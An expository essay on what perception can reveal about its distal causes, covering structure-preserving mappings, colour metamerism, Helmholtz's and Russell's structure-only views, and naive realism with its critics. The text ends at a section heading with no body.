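# What perception can know of its distal causes: structure, nature and internal representation

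## What it means for an inner state to track relations among its causes

Perception is the process by which an organism gains information about its surroundings through its senses. A perceiver has only its own states to rely on, such as nerve signals and experiences, but things at a distance cause those states, usually through several steps. Philosophers and scientists who study perception have long found it difficult to say how much about those things the states preserve, and how much of that the perceiver can know.

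When someone looks at a lemon in daylight, the peel absorbs some of the light and reflects the rest. Some of the reflected light enters the eye, which focuses it into an image on the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back. These cells absorb photons and change their electrical signals. Other cells combine the signals and pass them on to the brain, and the person sees a lemon. The lemon is the distal cause, the thing or event in the environment that starts the causal chain ending in a perceptual state. The pattern of light on the retina is the proximal stimulus, the energy or matter that reaches the sense organ. Strictly, the chain runs back past the lemon to the sun, and why the person counts as seeing the lemon and not the sunlight is a separate problem. The term "inner state" covers everything from the retina's first electrical signal to the experience.

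When someone sees a lemon, it affects them only through the proximal stimulus, the light that reaches the eye. A wax lemon that sends the same light to the eye produces the same inner state, while the real lemon at dusk produces a different one. Inner states therefore do not correspond one to one with outer things, and much of the debate is instead about relations. It asks whether, when one lemon is brighter than another or further to the left, some corresponding relation holds between the inner states they cause.

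### Mappings that preserve relations

A relation is something that holds between things, such as "is warmer than" or "lies between". The structure of a set of things is the pattern in which relations hold among them, regardless of what the things and relations are in themselves. Five pools ranked by warmth and five people ranked by height, with no ties, have the same structure, even though both the things and the relations differ.

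Let D be a set of distal causes with a relation R, and S a set of inner states with a relation R\*. Let f be the mapping that assigns to each cause the state it produces under fixed conditions. Then f is a homomorphism if, for every a and b in D,

a R b implies f(a) R\* f(b).

The condition is one-way, and it allows f to send several causes to one state. Rizza (2025) distinguishes it from a strong homomorphism, for which a R b holds if and only if f(a) R\* f(b) does. An isomorphism meets this two-way condition and is also one-to-one, so each state in S comes from exactly one cause in D.

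A small invented case shows the difference. A nerve cell in the skin can fire at only three rates, 5, 10 or 20 spikes per second. Pools of water at 8 and 12 degrees make it fire at 5, pools at 20 and 24 degrees at 10, and a pool at 41 degrees at 20. Take R as "is at most as warm as" and R\* as "is at most as fast as". Whenever one pool is at most as warm as another, the cell fires at most as fast for it, so the mapping is a homomorphism. It is no isomorphism, because neighbouring temperatures have merged. (The choice of "at most" matters. With "is colder than" and "is slower than" the mapping would fail the test, since 8 is less than 12 but the two rates are equal.)

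Anyone who knows that the mapping preserves this order can infer relative warmth from the firing rates. If the cell fires faster for one pool than for another, the first pool must be warmer, because otherwise its rate would be lower or the same. If the rates are equal, either pool could be warmer, or they could be the same temperature. But the definition alone guarantees very little, since a dead cell whose rate is always zero also satisfies it. How many different temperatures the cell maps to the same rate therefore matters as much as whether it preserves their order.

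Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, describe another way a mapping can go wrong. They imagine a creature that eats a single resource and sees only two shades of grey. If it sees light grey where there is a lot of the resource and dark grey elsewhere, the shades preserve the order of the amounts, though coarsely. If it sees light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both small and large ones, no ranking of the shades can match the order of the amounts, because dark grey would have to come both before and after light grey.

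Whether a mapping preserves structure also depends on which relation one asks about. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a 3,000 hertz tone, whose perceived loudness grows as sound amplitude raised to the power 0.67. Greater amplitude always gives greater loudness, so the mapping preserves order. It does not preserve equal steps, since amplitudes of 1, 2 and 3 units give loudness values of about 1, 1.59 and 2.09, and the second step is smaller than the first. A mapping can also preserve an operation. Wolff (2023) describes how putting two weights together in one pan of a balance corresponds to adding numbers, which makes numbers suitable for recording weight. Colour vision has a similar property.

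### From thirty-one numbers to three

A light's spectrum is the distribution of its power over wavelengths. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, represent a spectrum by 31 numbers, its power at every tenth nanometre from 400 to 700, which is roughly the visible range. Human daylight vision depends mainly on three types of retinal cell, the cones, with peak sensitivities at long, middle and short wavelengths. Each cone in effect counts the photons it absorbs. A photon's wavelength affects its chance of being absorbed, but not its effect on the cone once absorbed. Vision scientists call this univariance. If a cone absorbs one photon in ten at one wavelength and one in five at another, then 200 photons at the first wavelength and 100 at the second both yield 20 absorptions, and so the same signal.

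Write the spectrum as a column b of 31 numbers, and the sensitivities of the cones as a table C with three rows and 31 columns. The three cone signals are then

c = Cb,

so that each signal is a weighted sum of the 31 powers. Two lights b and b′ produce the same signals exactly when C(b − b′) = 0. That is three equations in 31 unknowns, and because none of the three rows is a combination of the others, the solutions form a space of 31 − 3 = 28 dimensions. Light can vary along 28 independent directions without any effect on the cones.

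Physically different lights that look the same are metamers. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* gives the example of a pure light of 580 nanometres, which looks yellow, and a suitable mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres. Two adjustable lights are enough for the match because the short-wavelength cones barely respond in this part of the spectrum, so only two cone signals need to be equalised. Smith and Pokorny (2003) point out in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination* that an observer cannot tell a light's spectrum from its appearance. Later processing cannot recover the spectrum if its only input is the three cone signals.

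A spectrum is the sum of a part that drives the cones and a remainder that has no effect on them. Viénot, Brettel and colleagues (2012) call this remainder a metameric black and note that it can still affect other light-sensitive cells in the retina, including the rods. The loss is therefore always relative to a set of receptors. No lamp could emit a metameric black by itself, because light cannot have negative power and, as Wandell (2015) observes, the difference between two metamers always has negative power somewhere in the spectrum.

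The figure of 28 depends on how finely the spectrum is sampled. Steps of 5 nanometres over the same range would give 61 numbers and a loss of 58. The figure also includes every way a spectrum could vary, but the spectra that reach an eye vary in fewer ways. Brainard and Stockman report that combinations of only four basic curves describe the reflectances of a large set of standard coloured papers well. If that held for surfaces in general, three cone signals under a known and constant light would miss about one of the dimensions in which surfaces differ. They add that nobody yet knows why natural spectra are so simple, or how general the finding is.

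What survives the reduction is considerable. Because the signals are weighted sums, the mapping preserves mixture and intensity:

C(b₁ + b₂) = Cb₁ + Cb₂ and C(kb) = k(Cb).

Superimposing two lights adds their cone signals, and doubling a light's power doubles all three signals. The mapping from lights to cone signals also preserves one kind of order, since a light with at least as much power as another at every wavelength produces at least as large a signal in every cone type. Observers' colour matches are consistent with this arithmetic. Two lights that match still match when the same light is added to both, or when both change in intensity by the same factor. These regularities are among Grassmann's laws, and according to Brainard and Stockman they have held up well in extensive tests. They let an experimenter measure matches for a small set of lights and predict the match for any mixture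 of them.

Matching experiments leave some of the inner structure undetermined. Brainard and Stockman show that they fix the three coordinates of colour only up to a linear transformation. If we stretch, shear or rotate the space of colours, the new coordinates predict the same matches. We therefore need other evidence to determine the distances and angles between colours. The cone signals alone also don't determine how a colour looks, because its appearance depends on its surroundings too.

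The the argument so far concerns lights, but people usually want to know about surfaces, such as the peel of a lemon. At each wavelength, the light from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. A difference in inner state therefore doesn't imply a difference in surface. Two patches of the same peel, one in sun and one in shade, produce different cone signals. The opposite error, taking different surfaces to be the same, can occur when two surfaces match under one light but not under another. Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency of Metamerism in Natural Scenes*, estimated how often such matches fail, using detailed spectral images of 50 scenes and a simulated change from bluish sky light to the light of a setting sun. Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, reports that in that work about 1% to 10% of the pairs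 that matched under the first light no longer matched under the second.

Foster then replaced the simulated change with real ones, using images taken between a minute and more than four hours apart, and the proportion rose to between 6% and over 60%. Moving shadows and the changing angle of the sun caused most of this rise, so the proportion does not measure metamerism alone. Among all pairs of surfaces, matching or not, it was only about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Both studies computed what a standard observer would see and did not test people. They suggest that misleading matches are rare among all pairs of surfaces but common among surfaces that look alike, where a perceiver would rely on them.

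Cone signals preserve some relations among surfaces. Nascimento, Ferreira and Foster (2002), in *Statistics of spatial cone-excitation ratios in natural scenes*, compared the cone signals from pairs of surfaces and found that, for large populations of pairs, the ratio of the two signals hardly changes when the light changes. The ratio therefore carries information about the surfaces, even though each signal varies with the light.

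### Four questions that need separate answers

Discussions of perception often run together four questions that the colour example allows one to keep apart:

- Which relations among the causes do the inner states preserve?
- Can the perceiver know that they preserve them?
- Can the perceiver know the nature of the causes?
- What do the inner states represent?

Whether an inner state preserves relations among its causes is a factual question about the causal chain, and someone who can measure both ends can investigate it. Cone signals preserve mixture and intensity relations among lights but lose many differences in spectrum.

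Knowing this is harder for the perceiver than for the colour scientist, who can measure spectra with an instrument. A person looking at two metamers has only two equal sets of cone signals, without the spectra or C. Prakash and colleagues argue that scientists also read their instruments with their own senses, so a law such as the one for loudness may relate only two kinds of observation, not perception and a world independent of observers. If they are right, nobody can check the mapping from outside perception, but it may still preserve some structure.

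Philosophers use "the nature of the causes", or their "intrinsic nature", to mean what things are like in themselves, apart from their relations and effects. Not knowing this nature is different from losing 28 dimensions. A spectrometer recovers the lost numbers, but they only add structure, by describing more fully how a light's power is spread over wavelengths. They don't help settle whether light has some further nature that this description leaves out, or whether anyone could know it.

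An inner state's content is what the state represents, and so it sets the conditions under which the state is correct or mistaken. The cone signals correspond in some respect to the light at the retina, the peel and the daylight in the kitchen, so correspondence alone does not determine which of these they represent. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, holds that a transfer of structure is necessary but not sufficient for successful representation. *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006) similarly holds that a homomorphism makes something a potential representation, while a causal or intentional mechanism determines its actual target. Other philosophers appeal to how the correspondence is used. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation roughly as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task, but doubts that the concept can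 serve the theoretical purposes that recent writers have for it.

Prakash and colleagues call a perception "veridical" when the mapping behind it is a homomorphism of the world's structure, and they equate this with truth in the ordinary sense of reporting how things are. But the creature described earlier, which sees light grey only for medium amounts of its food, can perceive correctly even though its shades scramble the order of the amounts. If light grey represents "a medium amount here", the creature is right every time it sees light grey. An argument that perception does not preserve an order therefore does not automatically show that perception is incorrect.

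Three positions dominate the debate. The structure-only view holds that we can know only the structure of outer causes. Its classic source is Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century account of sensations as signs. A rival view holds that we perceive the things themselves, so a person who sees a lemon is aware of the lemon and at least some of its qualities, not just of a pattern it shares with other possible causes. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's interface theory holds that evolved perception guides action without preserving even the structure of the world.

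## The view that only the structure of outer causes can be known

The structure-only view grew out of nineteenth-century research on the nerves. One theory of the time was that objects leave their form on the sensory nerves, as a key leaves its shape in wax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hermann von Helmholtz*, the physiologist Johannes Müller objected that this theory could not explain how two retinal images yield a single view, or why people see things upright when the retinal images are upside down. He proposed instead what became known as the law of specific nerve energies, which states that each sensory nerve produces only its own kind of sensation, whatever excites it.

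Helmholtz described the evidence for the law in *The Facts of Perception*, a Berlin lecture of 1878. Light entering the eye produces a sensation of light, but so do an electric current and a blow to the eyeball. People once thought that the eye itself gave off light in such cases, but Müller showed that it does not. One stimulus can also produce different sensations in different nerves. Vibrations that the eye registers as light feel warm on the skin, and vibrations of the air produce a flutter on the skin and a sound in the ear. The sensations of light and warmth differ so much that physicists once believed light and radiant heat were separate agents.

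Helmholtz distinguished differences between the senses from differences within one sense. A person can pass from blue through violet to scarlet by small steps, but it makes no sense to ask whether sweetness is more like red or more like blue. The nerve alone determines which sense a sensation belongs to, while the outer object helps determine which sensation occurs within that sense. Even within one sense, different lights can produce the same sensation. Red light mixed with green-blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine.

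Historians describe Helmholtz's debt to Müller differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his research as conflicting with Müller's doctrine, while Patton, in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, quotes him restating the doctrine as something physiology had established. Both accounts can be right, because Helmholtz kept the claim that the nerve fixes the kind of sensation but rejected Müller's further idea that an inborn arrangement of the nerves matches sensations to objects. He thought perceivers learn the match from experience.

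### Signs and the laws behind them

If the same cause can produce light in one nerve and warmth in another, the sensation can hardly be a likeness of the cause. Helmholtz concluded that sensations are signs of outer things, not images of them. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, as a statue resembles a person in form, whereas a sign, such as a person's written name, need not resemble its object at all. He required only that the same object always produce the same sign under the same conditions. He inferred that different signs always indicate different causes or influences.

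That last step follows by logic. Let g assign a sign to each pair of an object and a set of conditions. If g(a, c) and g(b, d) are different signs, then (a, c) and (b, d) are different pairs. But the objects may be the same and only the conditions different, and the conditions include the state of the perceiver's own body. Equal signs also don't imply equal causes, since different mixtures can all look white.

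Helmholtz thought that this relation alone was enough to reveal the laws of nature, according to which certain consequences follow whenever certain conditions recur. If things of the same kind always produce the same signs, a regular sequence among things will produce a regular sequence among signs. His example is a berry that forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens. People who eat such berries can learn that a red look and a sweet taste occur together without knowing what pigment or sugar is like in itself.

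The derivation starts from a law in the berry and arrives at a regularity in sensation, whereas a perceiver has to reason in the opposite direction. That inference can go wrong. Someone who glances at a bright lamp and then at a white wall regularly sees a dark patch, but the regularity comes from the eye and tells the person nothing about the wall. Patton accordingly describes Helmholtz's inferences from sensations to outer things as abductive, meaning that they reason to whatever would best explain the sensations. (Helmholtz gave voluntary movement a large part in sorting the outer regularities from the perceiver's own.)

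### Realism as a hypothesis

Helmholtz did not claim to have proved that outer causes exist. He considered a dreamer who seems to push a boat off from the shore and then watches the surroundings change position. The dreamer decides to act and perceives the result, yet both the decision and the perception are mental events. A dream that obeyed the laws of nature throughout would be almost impossible to tell from waking life. He therefore saw no way to refute even the most extreme idealism, which holds that the material world is only the perceiver's own ideas. He thought this view improbable and unsatisfactory, but not contradictory.

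Helmholtz considered realism, the view that a material world exists independently of our ideas, the simplest hypothesis. He added that a very large number of cases confirm it and that it is an unusually useful guide to action. But he granted that an idealist can say that perceptions occur as if material things existed. This idealist expects exactly the same perceptions as a realist, so no observation can favour realism over idealism. The choice has to rest on simplicity and usefulness, and Helmholtz accepted that researchers must sometimes choose between hypotheses on grounds of probability, or even of aesthetic or moral feeling.

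He took a similar view of causality. To infer a law from observed regularities, we must already assume that events follow laws, and any attempt to prove this from experience would use the same kind of inference. He therefore called the law of causality a priori, meaning that it does not rest on experience, and said that only its results justify using it. We might have lived in a world where every atom differed from every other and nothing was stable, and then there would have been no regularities for the signs to reveal.

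Scholars still dispute whether Helmholtz remained a causal realist, someone who holds that sensations have causes outside the mind and that we can infer those causes from the sensations. His 1878 lecture supports both answers. Early on, he describes sensations as effects that objective causes produce in our organs. Later he says that once we are convinced a law holds in every case, we recognise it as something independent of our ideas and call it a cause. A "cause" in this sense may be only a stable law among appearances.

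*Helmholtz on Perceptual Properties* (Tracz 2018) surveys the dispute. Gary Hatfield holds that Helmholtz eventually rejected causal realism, and so could no longer use the law of causality to infer an external world. Michael Friedman and Scott Edgar also deny that the law, as Helmholtz understood it, applies to objects independent of the mind, but McDonald disagrees with them. Michael Heidelberger goes further and calls Helmholtz an idealist, though Helmholtz denied being one. Patton, who relies mostly on the *Physiological Optics* of 1867, reads Helmholtz as making well-grounded inferences from sensations to their external sources.

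Part of the disagreement may arise because Helmholtz changed his mind. In 1867 he allowed only one real agreement between perceptions and the world, the order of events in time. Gregor Schiemann, whom Tracz cites, argues that Helmholtz gave up even this after 1870.

Tracz agrees with Hatfield, Friedman and Edgar about the law of causality, but he denies that Helmholtz confined perception to our own inner states. On his reading, we perceive properties that objects have in relation to our sense organs. Helmholtz's example was cinnabar, a mineral that looks red to most people and black or dark grey-yellow to those who cannot see red. He held that neither sensation is more correct. Just as a substance is soluble only in relation to some liquid, cinnabar is red only for eyes of a certain kind. If so, people know something true of the mineral and remain ignorant only of what it is like apart from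 all such relations. This knowledge goes slightly beyond structure, because it includes the fact that a particular thing affects a particular sort of eye.

### Russell's inference from percepts to physics

Bertrand Russell gave the structure-only view a more exact form in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He used "percept" for the event we call a perception, such as seeing the sun. A long causal chain runs from the sun to this event, so he concluded that we are directly aware only of the percept and have to infer the sun.

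Russell also admitted that he could not prove that percepts have outer causes, since a world containing only percepts involves no contradiction. He relied on cases in which outer causes better explain what people observe. Suppose someone fires a gun on a hilltop every day at noon. The further away the spectators are, the longer they wait between seeing the flash and hearing the shot. It is natural to suppose that something travels from the gun to the spectators, even through places where nobody is listening. Or suppose two men talk in a room where a third man hides behind a curtain, next to a camera and a recording machine. If his memory later agrees with both records, it is hard to believe that nothing happened in the room beyond what he perceived.

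In the main rival theory Russell considered, only percepts are real, and everything else in physics is a set of calculated, imaginary percepts. Talk of an unobserved tree would then be shorthand for the percepts that observers would have if they went there. Russell granted that this theory preserves all of physics, at least formally, but he rejected it as implausible, mainly because the laws governing real events would then refer to imaginary ones.

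Russell's inference to structure starts from the principle that differences in percepts imply differences in stimuli. He used "stimulus" for the event just outside the sense organ, roughly the proximal stimulus. Suppose someone hears a low, a middle and a high note. The notes sound different, so three different stimuli must have reached the ear. The notes also form a series from low to high, and Russell assumed that the stimuli form a series too, ordered by some property that corresponds causally to pitch. Physicists identify that property as the frequency of vibration. The listener, however, can infer only that the stimuli have such an order, and learns nothing from this about their intrinsic nature.

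Russell defined sameness of structure as isomorphism. An accurate map has the same structure as the region it shows, and a gramophone record has the same structure as the music. He pointed out that two relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, including everything that can be expressed mathematically. For example, "lower than" is transitive for notes if, whenever A is lower than B and B is lower than C, A is lower than C. In that case, the matching relation among the stimuli is transitive too.

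In his view, this explains why our knowledge of physics is mathematical. We may infer something about the stimuli from the difference between blue and red, but not from the blueness of blue. Similarly, if one person's sensations of red and green were swapped relative to another's, the two could never discover it, and the swap would do no harm. But if one of them saw a single colour where the other saw two, they could discover this, because their patterns of differences would not match.

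To extend the inference from the air at the ear or the light at the eye to distal causes, Russell added the principle of continuity. He treated the percept as a late stage of a process that begins at the source and continues through the eye, the optic nerve and part of the brain. He also compared the percepts of many observers. When people look at a penny from different places, its apparent size and shape vary according to the laws of perspective, so their percepts can be arranged around a common centre. He placed the penny at that centre and assumed that events of the same group also occur where there is no observer. He described this continuity as a hypothesis that simplifies the laws, and did not think anyone could demonstrate it.

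Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared knowing only the structure of outer causes to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. He could learn that two patches have the same colour and that a third lies between them, but not what the colours look like. The comparison is helpful, but the blind man is better placed than we are in two ways. Someone who has seen the picture describes it to him, whereas nobody has ever compared a percept with a stimulus from outside perception. He also knows from touch what "between" means, but on the strictest version of Russell's view, we have no such acquaintance with the relations among outer things.

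Scholars disagree about whether Russell held the strictest version of this view. Elkind and Shipley argue that he did not. They say that from 1912 onwards he believed that we know relations of space and time from experience, and that the same relations hold among events nobody perceives. They disagree with William Demopoulos, who reads Russell as inferring a physical world whose relations we never experience. In a 1928 letter to Newman, Russell wrote that he had always assumed continuity between percepts and other events, and had not noticed that his statements seemed to deny it.

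The letter is good evidence of what he believed, but the book's wording fits their reading less well. He wrote there that physical direction need share only certain logical properties with visual direction. Elkind and Shipley also cite his remark that we may identify psychological time with physical time. His reason, however, was that we infer both, and that inferences of this kind allow us to know only logical or mathematical properties.

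### Where the inference holds and where it fails

The principle about differences is weaker than the example of pitch suggests. A listener can use it to infer that three notes had three different stimuli, but not to put those stimuli in order. Calling a stimulus "lower" because it causes a lower note would only restate the order of the notes. To infer an order in the stimuli themselves, Russell needed a further postulate, that a complex cause has a structure similar to that of its effect. He stated this postulate openly and took it for granted. Newman later objected that knowing only the structure, without knowing which relation has it, amounts to almost no knowledge.

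The principle that different percepts have different causes also needs restrictions. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, a viewer often sees first one picture and then the other, an effect called binocular rivalry. The percept changes although the pictures do not. Russell mostly applied the principle to percepts that one person has at the same time, so rivalry doesn't refute it. Helmholtz could reply that the conditions have changed, since something in the viewer's brain must differ. Then the new percept indicates a change in the viewer, not in the pictures.

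Double vision poses a different problem, because a tired person may see two lamps where there is one. Each eye receives its own image, so there are two proximal stimuli, and the principle holds for them. It fails only when the person infers two lamps.

Chance also limits the principle. If a flash leads on average to 20 absorptions in a cone, the number typically varies by about four from one identical flash to the next. A small difference in inner state may therefore not reflect any difference in the light. Repeated observations can average out this variation, so the limit is more practical than fundamental.

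The more serious limitation, which Russell acknowledged, is that different stimuli can produce the same percept. When a man frowns, someone a few feet away sees the change, but an observer half a mile away does not. Two glasses of water may look alike although only one causes typhoid. Russell called two systems "semi-similar" when many members of one correspond to a single member of the other, which is close to a homomorphism that maps different causes to the same percept. The only inference that then remains valid is from different percepts to different stimuli.

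Russell at one point treated it as a practical difficulty that slightly different stimuli may give indistinguishable percepts, since the usual methods of measurement can reduce the error. But metameric lights, which look the same, can have very different spectra, and looking more carefully will not reveal the difference. Other instruments can help if the hidden difference has some other effect, as a microscope can show which glass contains the bacteria. But Russell conceded that even when no known effect differs, we cannot be sure that the stimuli are alike. He gave this as the basic reason why other theories might always fit the known facts as well as our own.

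A percept may also differ in structure from its own stimulus. The light that makes a surface look red vibrates rapidly, while the sensation of red seems steady. Russell replied that the correspondence requires only that different processes produce different percepts, and added that the percept might flicker without our noticing. On his account, we can still infer the pattern of differences between stimuli from our percepts, such as the order of notes in a tune. But the internal structure of a single stimulus may have no counterpart in the percept it causes.

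The inference also depends on the assumption that causal laws are simple. Russell observed that a person could fit almost any series of percepts to some law by inventing enough unperceived matter or making the law complicated enough. The claim that events follow laws therefore does little by itself to narrow down what the causes are like. He thought it remarkable that simple laws work so often, and he took scientific induction to be the assumption that the simplest law that fits the known facts will also fit new ones. If the transfer of energy followed rules as complicated as those for the transfer of English land, he wrote, we would never discover them. Even if perceivers in such a world had senses as sharp as ours, their percepts would fit many incompatible accounts of the structure outside.

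## The view that perception reaches the things themselves

Helmholtz and Russell started from the perceiver's own states and asked what the perceiver could infer from them. Naive realists reject this starting point. On their view, someone who sees a lemon doesn't have to infer from a sensation that a lemon is there.

French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, defend the view as two claims. The first is that the things we perceive exist, and are the way they are, whether or not anyone experiences them. The second is that these things are constituents of our experiences and partly make those experiences what they are. French and Phillips compare an experience to an event, such as a car hitting a wall. The car is a constituent of the crash, and that crash could not happen without it. Similarly, the lemon is a constituent of the experience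 of seeing it, though not spatially inside it, and nobody could have that experience if the lemon did not exist.

These claims concern what an experience consists in. Naive realists accept that light, the retina and the brain cause the experience. Their two main rivals are sense-datum theorists and representationalists. Sense-datum theorists hold that we are directly aware only of mental items, such as a yellow patch that exists only while someone experiences it. Representationalists agree with naive realists that we see lemons, but they think the experience is a state that represents a lemon and could occur with no lemon present.

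People usually find naive realism natural because it fits how perception seems to them. When asked what they see, they describe trees and deer, not patches of colour. David Hume granted that everyone begins as a naive realist, but he thought a little philosophy could refute the view. He argued that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, while the real table stays the same size, and concluded that we see only an image of the table.

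French and Phillips answer arguments of this kind by holding that what an experience is like depends on both the object and the way the person is related to it. A red car looks red in daylight and orange under a street lamp, though the person sees the same car and the same redness both times. Likewise, Hume's table can look different from further away without anyone seeing an image. But if viewing conditions help to determine how a thing looks, its look does not by itself show what the thing is like.

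### How we can think of independent objects

The philosopher John Campbell argues that we need naive realism to explain how we can think about objects that exist independently of minds. He takes the problem from George Berkeley, who denied that material things exist unperceived. Cassam reconstructs Berkeley's reasoning in *Tackling Berkeley's Puzzle*. To have the concept of a mind-independent object, a person must conceive of it as something that can exist unperceived, and experience has to explain how the person can do this. But experience seems unable to explain this if all it gives us is images that exist only while someone has them. Berkeley concluded that we have no such concept, and that by "tree" we mean something that depends on a mind.

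Few philosophers now accept that conclusion. In *Berkeley's Puzzle*, a review of Campbell and Cassam's book, Frey (2015) reports that Campbell blames the assumption about experience and argues by ruling out the alternatives. The first alternative is Helmholtz's view that sensations are reliable signs of outer causes. Campbell objects that nobody can find the cause of a sensation by attending to it, that different causes can produce the same sensation, and that an unconscious state could have the same causes. He concludes that what the sensation is like contributes nothing to our understanding of its cause.

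Campbell also rejects the view that experiences represent outer things. He argues that our only accounts of representation are causal, and that an unconscious state could represent the same things, so the conscious character of experience again has no explanatory role. He concludes that the lemon's own yellow must make up the yellow of the experience, and that the lemon's presence in experience is what allows us to think of it.

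Cassam objects that an object can be part of someone's experience without giving them concepts of all its properties. Gold has the atomic number 79, but looking at a lump of gold doesn't give anyone the concept of an atomic number, even if the gold is a constituent of their experience. Likewise, an object's being mind-independent isn't enough to supply the concept of mind-independence. He also defends representationalists against the charge that they offer only mental images, arguing that what matters is what an image represents, and that a mind-dependent image can represent something mind-independent.

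In his book with Campbell, Cassam argues that experience represents objects as constant and persisting, and that a perceiver needs no concepts for this. Campbell replies that such constancy yields only a thin notion of independence, and that unconscious states can achieve it too. Frey thinks Campbell has found something that needs explaining, because Cassam accepts that unconscious states can represent the same objects but says little about what consciousness adds. He finds neither account satisfactory, however. Knowles also finds Campbell's arguments unconvincing.

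The gold example seems to count only against the simplest argument that contact with a thing gives us a concept of it. Campbell has a longer argument, on which experience justifies us in reasoning about objects as things that carry causal influence from one place and time to another. For example, a lemon that someone dropped yesterday is still bruised today. But that reasoning concerns causal relations, and Russell could accept it. If Campbell's argument succeeds, it explains how we can think of independent things. To show that we also know their nature, he needs his further claim that the quality we find in experience is the object's own.

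### Whether seeing a colour reveals what it is

In *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston (1992) states that further claim precisely and calls it Revelation. Applied to canary yellow, it says that an ordinary visual experience of a canary yellow thing fully reveals the colour's intrinsic nature. On this view, science can add which things have the colour and what accompanies it, but nothing about what canary yellow itself is. Johnston quotes Russell, who wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* that he knew a colour "perfectly and completely" when he saw it. If the colour belongs to outer things, Revelation directly contradicts the structure-only view.

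Johnston lists Revelation among five beliefs that have some claim to be central to our idea of colour. The other four are that some of our standard examples of canary yellow really are canary yellow; that being canary yellow sometimes causes things to look canary yellow to us (Explanation); that each shade has its own place in a network of similarities and differences (Unity); and that looking at something can justify us in believing it is canary yellow. He then argues that Revelation and Explanation cannot both be true.

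Research on colour vision leaves three kinds of property that might cause a canary to look yellow:

- One is the microscopic make-up of its surface. Someone who has seen the colour perfectly well may know nothing about this, so the experience does not reveal its nature.
- Another is a disposition to affect light, such as the fraction the surface reflects at each wavelength. The same objection applies.
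- The last is the disposition to look canary yellow to people. Here experience could reveal everything. Johnston once felt sick after eating an apricot on a rough sea crossing, and by taking the nausea as an effect of the apricot he knew all there was to know about its power to nauseate him in those conditions. But a disposition of this sort is a relation to perceivers, and steady colours don't look like relations. The shifting colours on the back of a compact disc do, because they visibly change as the viewer moves.

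None of the three has the nature that Revelation assigns to canary yellow. A colour with that nature could cause our experiences only by duplicating the work of causes we already know about, which Johnston considers bizarre. He doesn't conclude that nothing is coloured, because he thinks we can give up or weaken Revelation and still call properties that satisfy the other four beliefs "colours". Galen Strawson disagrees, because he holds that nothing could count as a colour unless experience fully revealed its nature.

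Johnston's argument relies on how steady colours look, and a critic might doubt that something looks non-relational just because no relation is visible. But the first two cases don't depend on this point, and they are enough to show that seeing a lemon does not reveal the nature of its surface. The belief that survives, Unity, is about relations among shades. If colours are dispositions to look a certain way, seeing them may reveal their whole nature, but that nature consists in an effect on perceivers, much like the redness of Helmholtz's cinnabar.

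### Hallucinations and nerves

Naive realists also have to answer the argument from hallucination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out in two premises. The first is that no ordinary object is directly present to a person who is hallucinating. The second is that the same account must apply to hallucinating and to perceiving. Together they imply that no ordinary object is directly present when we perceive, either. These hallucinations are imagined cases that a person could not tell from perception by introspection. They need not resemble what drugs or illness produce, and most philosophers accept that they are possible.

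The first premise follows from how philosophers define hallucination here, so naive realists usually reject the second. Their position, called disjunctivism, is that an experience that seems to be of a lemon is either a case of seeing one or a fundamentally different state that merely seems like seeing one. As French and Phillips note, being unable to tell two things apart does not show that they are of the same kind. J. L. Austin's example was a bar of soap that looks just like a lemon. Indistinguishability also need not hold in both directions. A dreamer may be unable to tell that she is not awake, although when awake she can tell that she is not dreaming.

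As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, naive realism requires disjunctivism but does not follow from it. Someone could hold that perceiving and hallucinating differ in kind without making the lemon a constituent of either. The disjunctivist reply also gives a person no way to tell whether she is perceiving or hallucinating, so it does not refute Helmholtz's idealist. It removes one reason for thinking that we never see lemons, but leaves open what seeing a lemon tells us about its nature.

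A second argument against naive realism starts from Müller's law, which held that the kind of sensation depends on the nerve, whatever excites it. Tyler Burge makes a similar case from modern vision science. He takes it to assume that the proximal stimulus, together with the perceiver's psychological and neural condition, determines the perceptual state. On that assumption, if the retina receives the same light and the brain is in the same condition, the same kind of state results whether or not there is a lemon. Naive realists hold that the experiences with and without the lemon differ fundamentally. Burge considers this view so plainly at odds with science that he compares it to Hegel's claim that there are seven planets.

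French and Phillips accept that vision scientists study states that represent the likely distal cause, and that these states can be the same whether or not a lemon is present. But they argue that nothing in the science requires us to identify those states with conscious seeing. They borrow an analogy from Campbell, who asks us to imagine a pane of glass that stays clear only if something constantly adjusts it to the scene behind it. The adjustment might require very complex computation, but a person looking through the glass would see the scene, not the computation. On this view, the brain's representations similarly help to put us in contact with the lemon.

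If brain activity alone can produce a hallucination that seems exactly like seeing a lemon, it might seem enough to explain what seeing one is like, and a critic can ask what the lemon contributes. M. G. F. Martin answers that all there is to say about what the hallucination is like is that the person cannot tell it from seeing a lemon. We therefore have to understand seeing first, and cannot use the hallucination to explain what seeing is like. French and Phillips acknowledge that this account is controversial.

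Their reply shows that naive realism is consistent with vision science, but not that it is true. They add that nobody can see a lemon that isn't there, whereas the brain's representation of a lemon could occur without one. Representationalists can explain this by saying that a person sees a lemon only when a lemon causes the representation in the right way. That account needs only one kind of perceptual state, which favours it unless naive realists can show that it leaves something out. On either view, the brain's adjustments may affect how the lemon looks, so the reply does not show that we can know what the lemon is like in itself.

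### Information in the light

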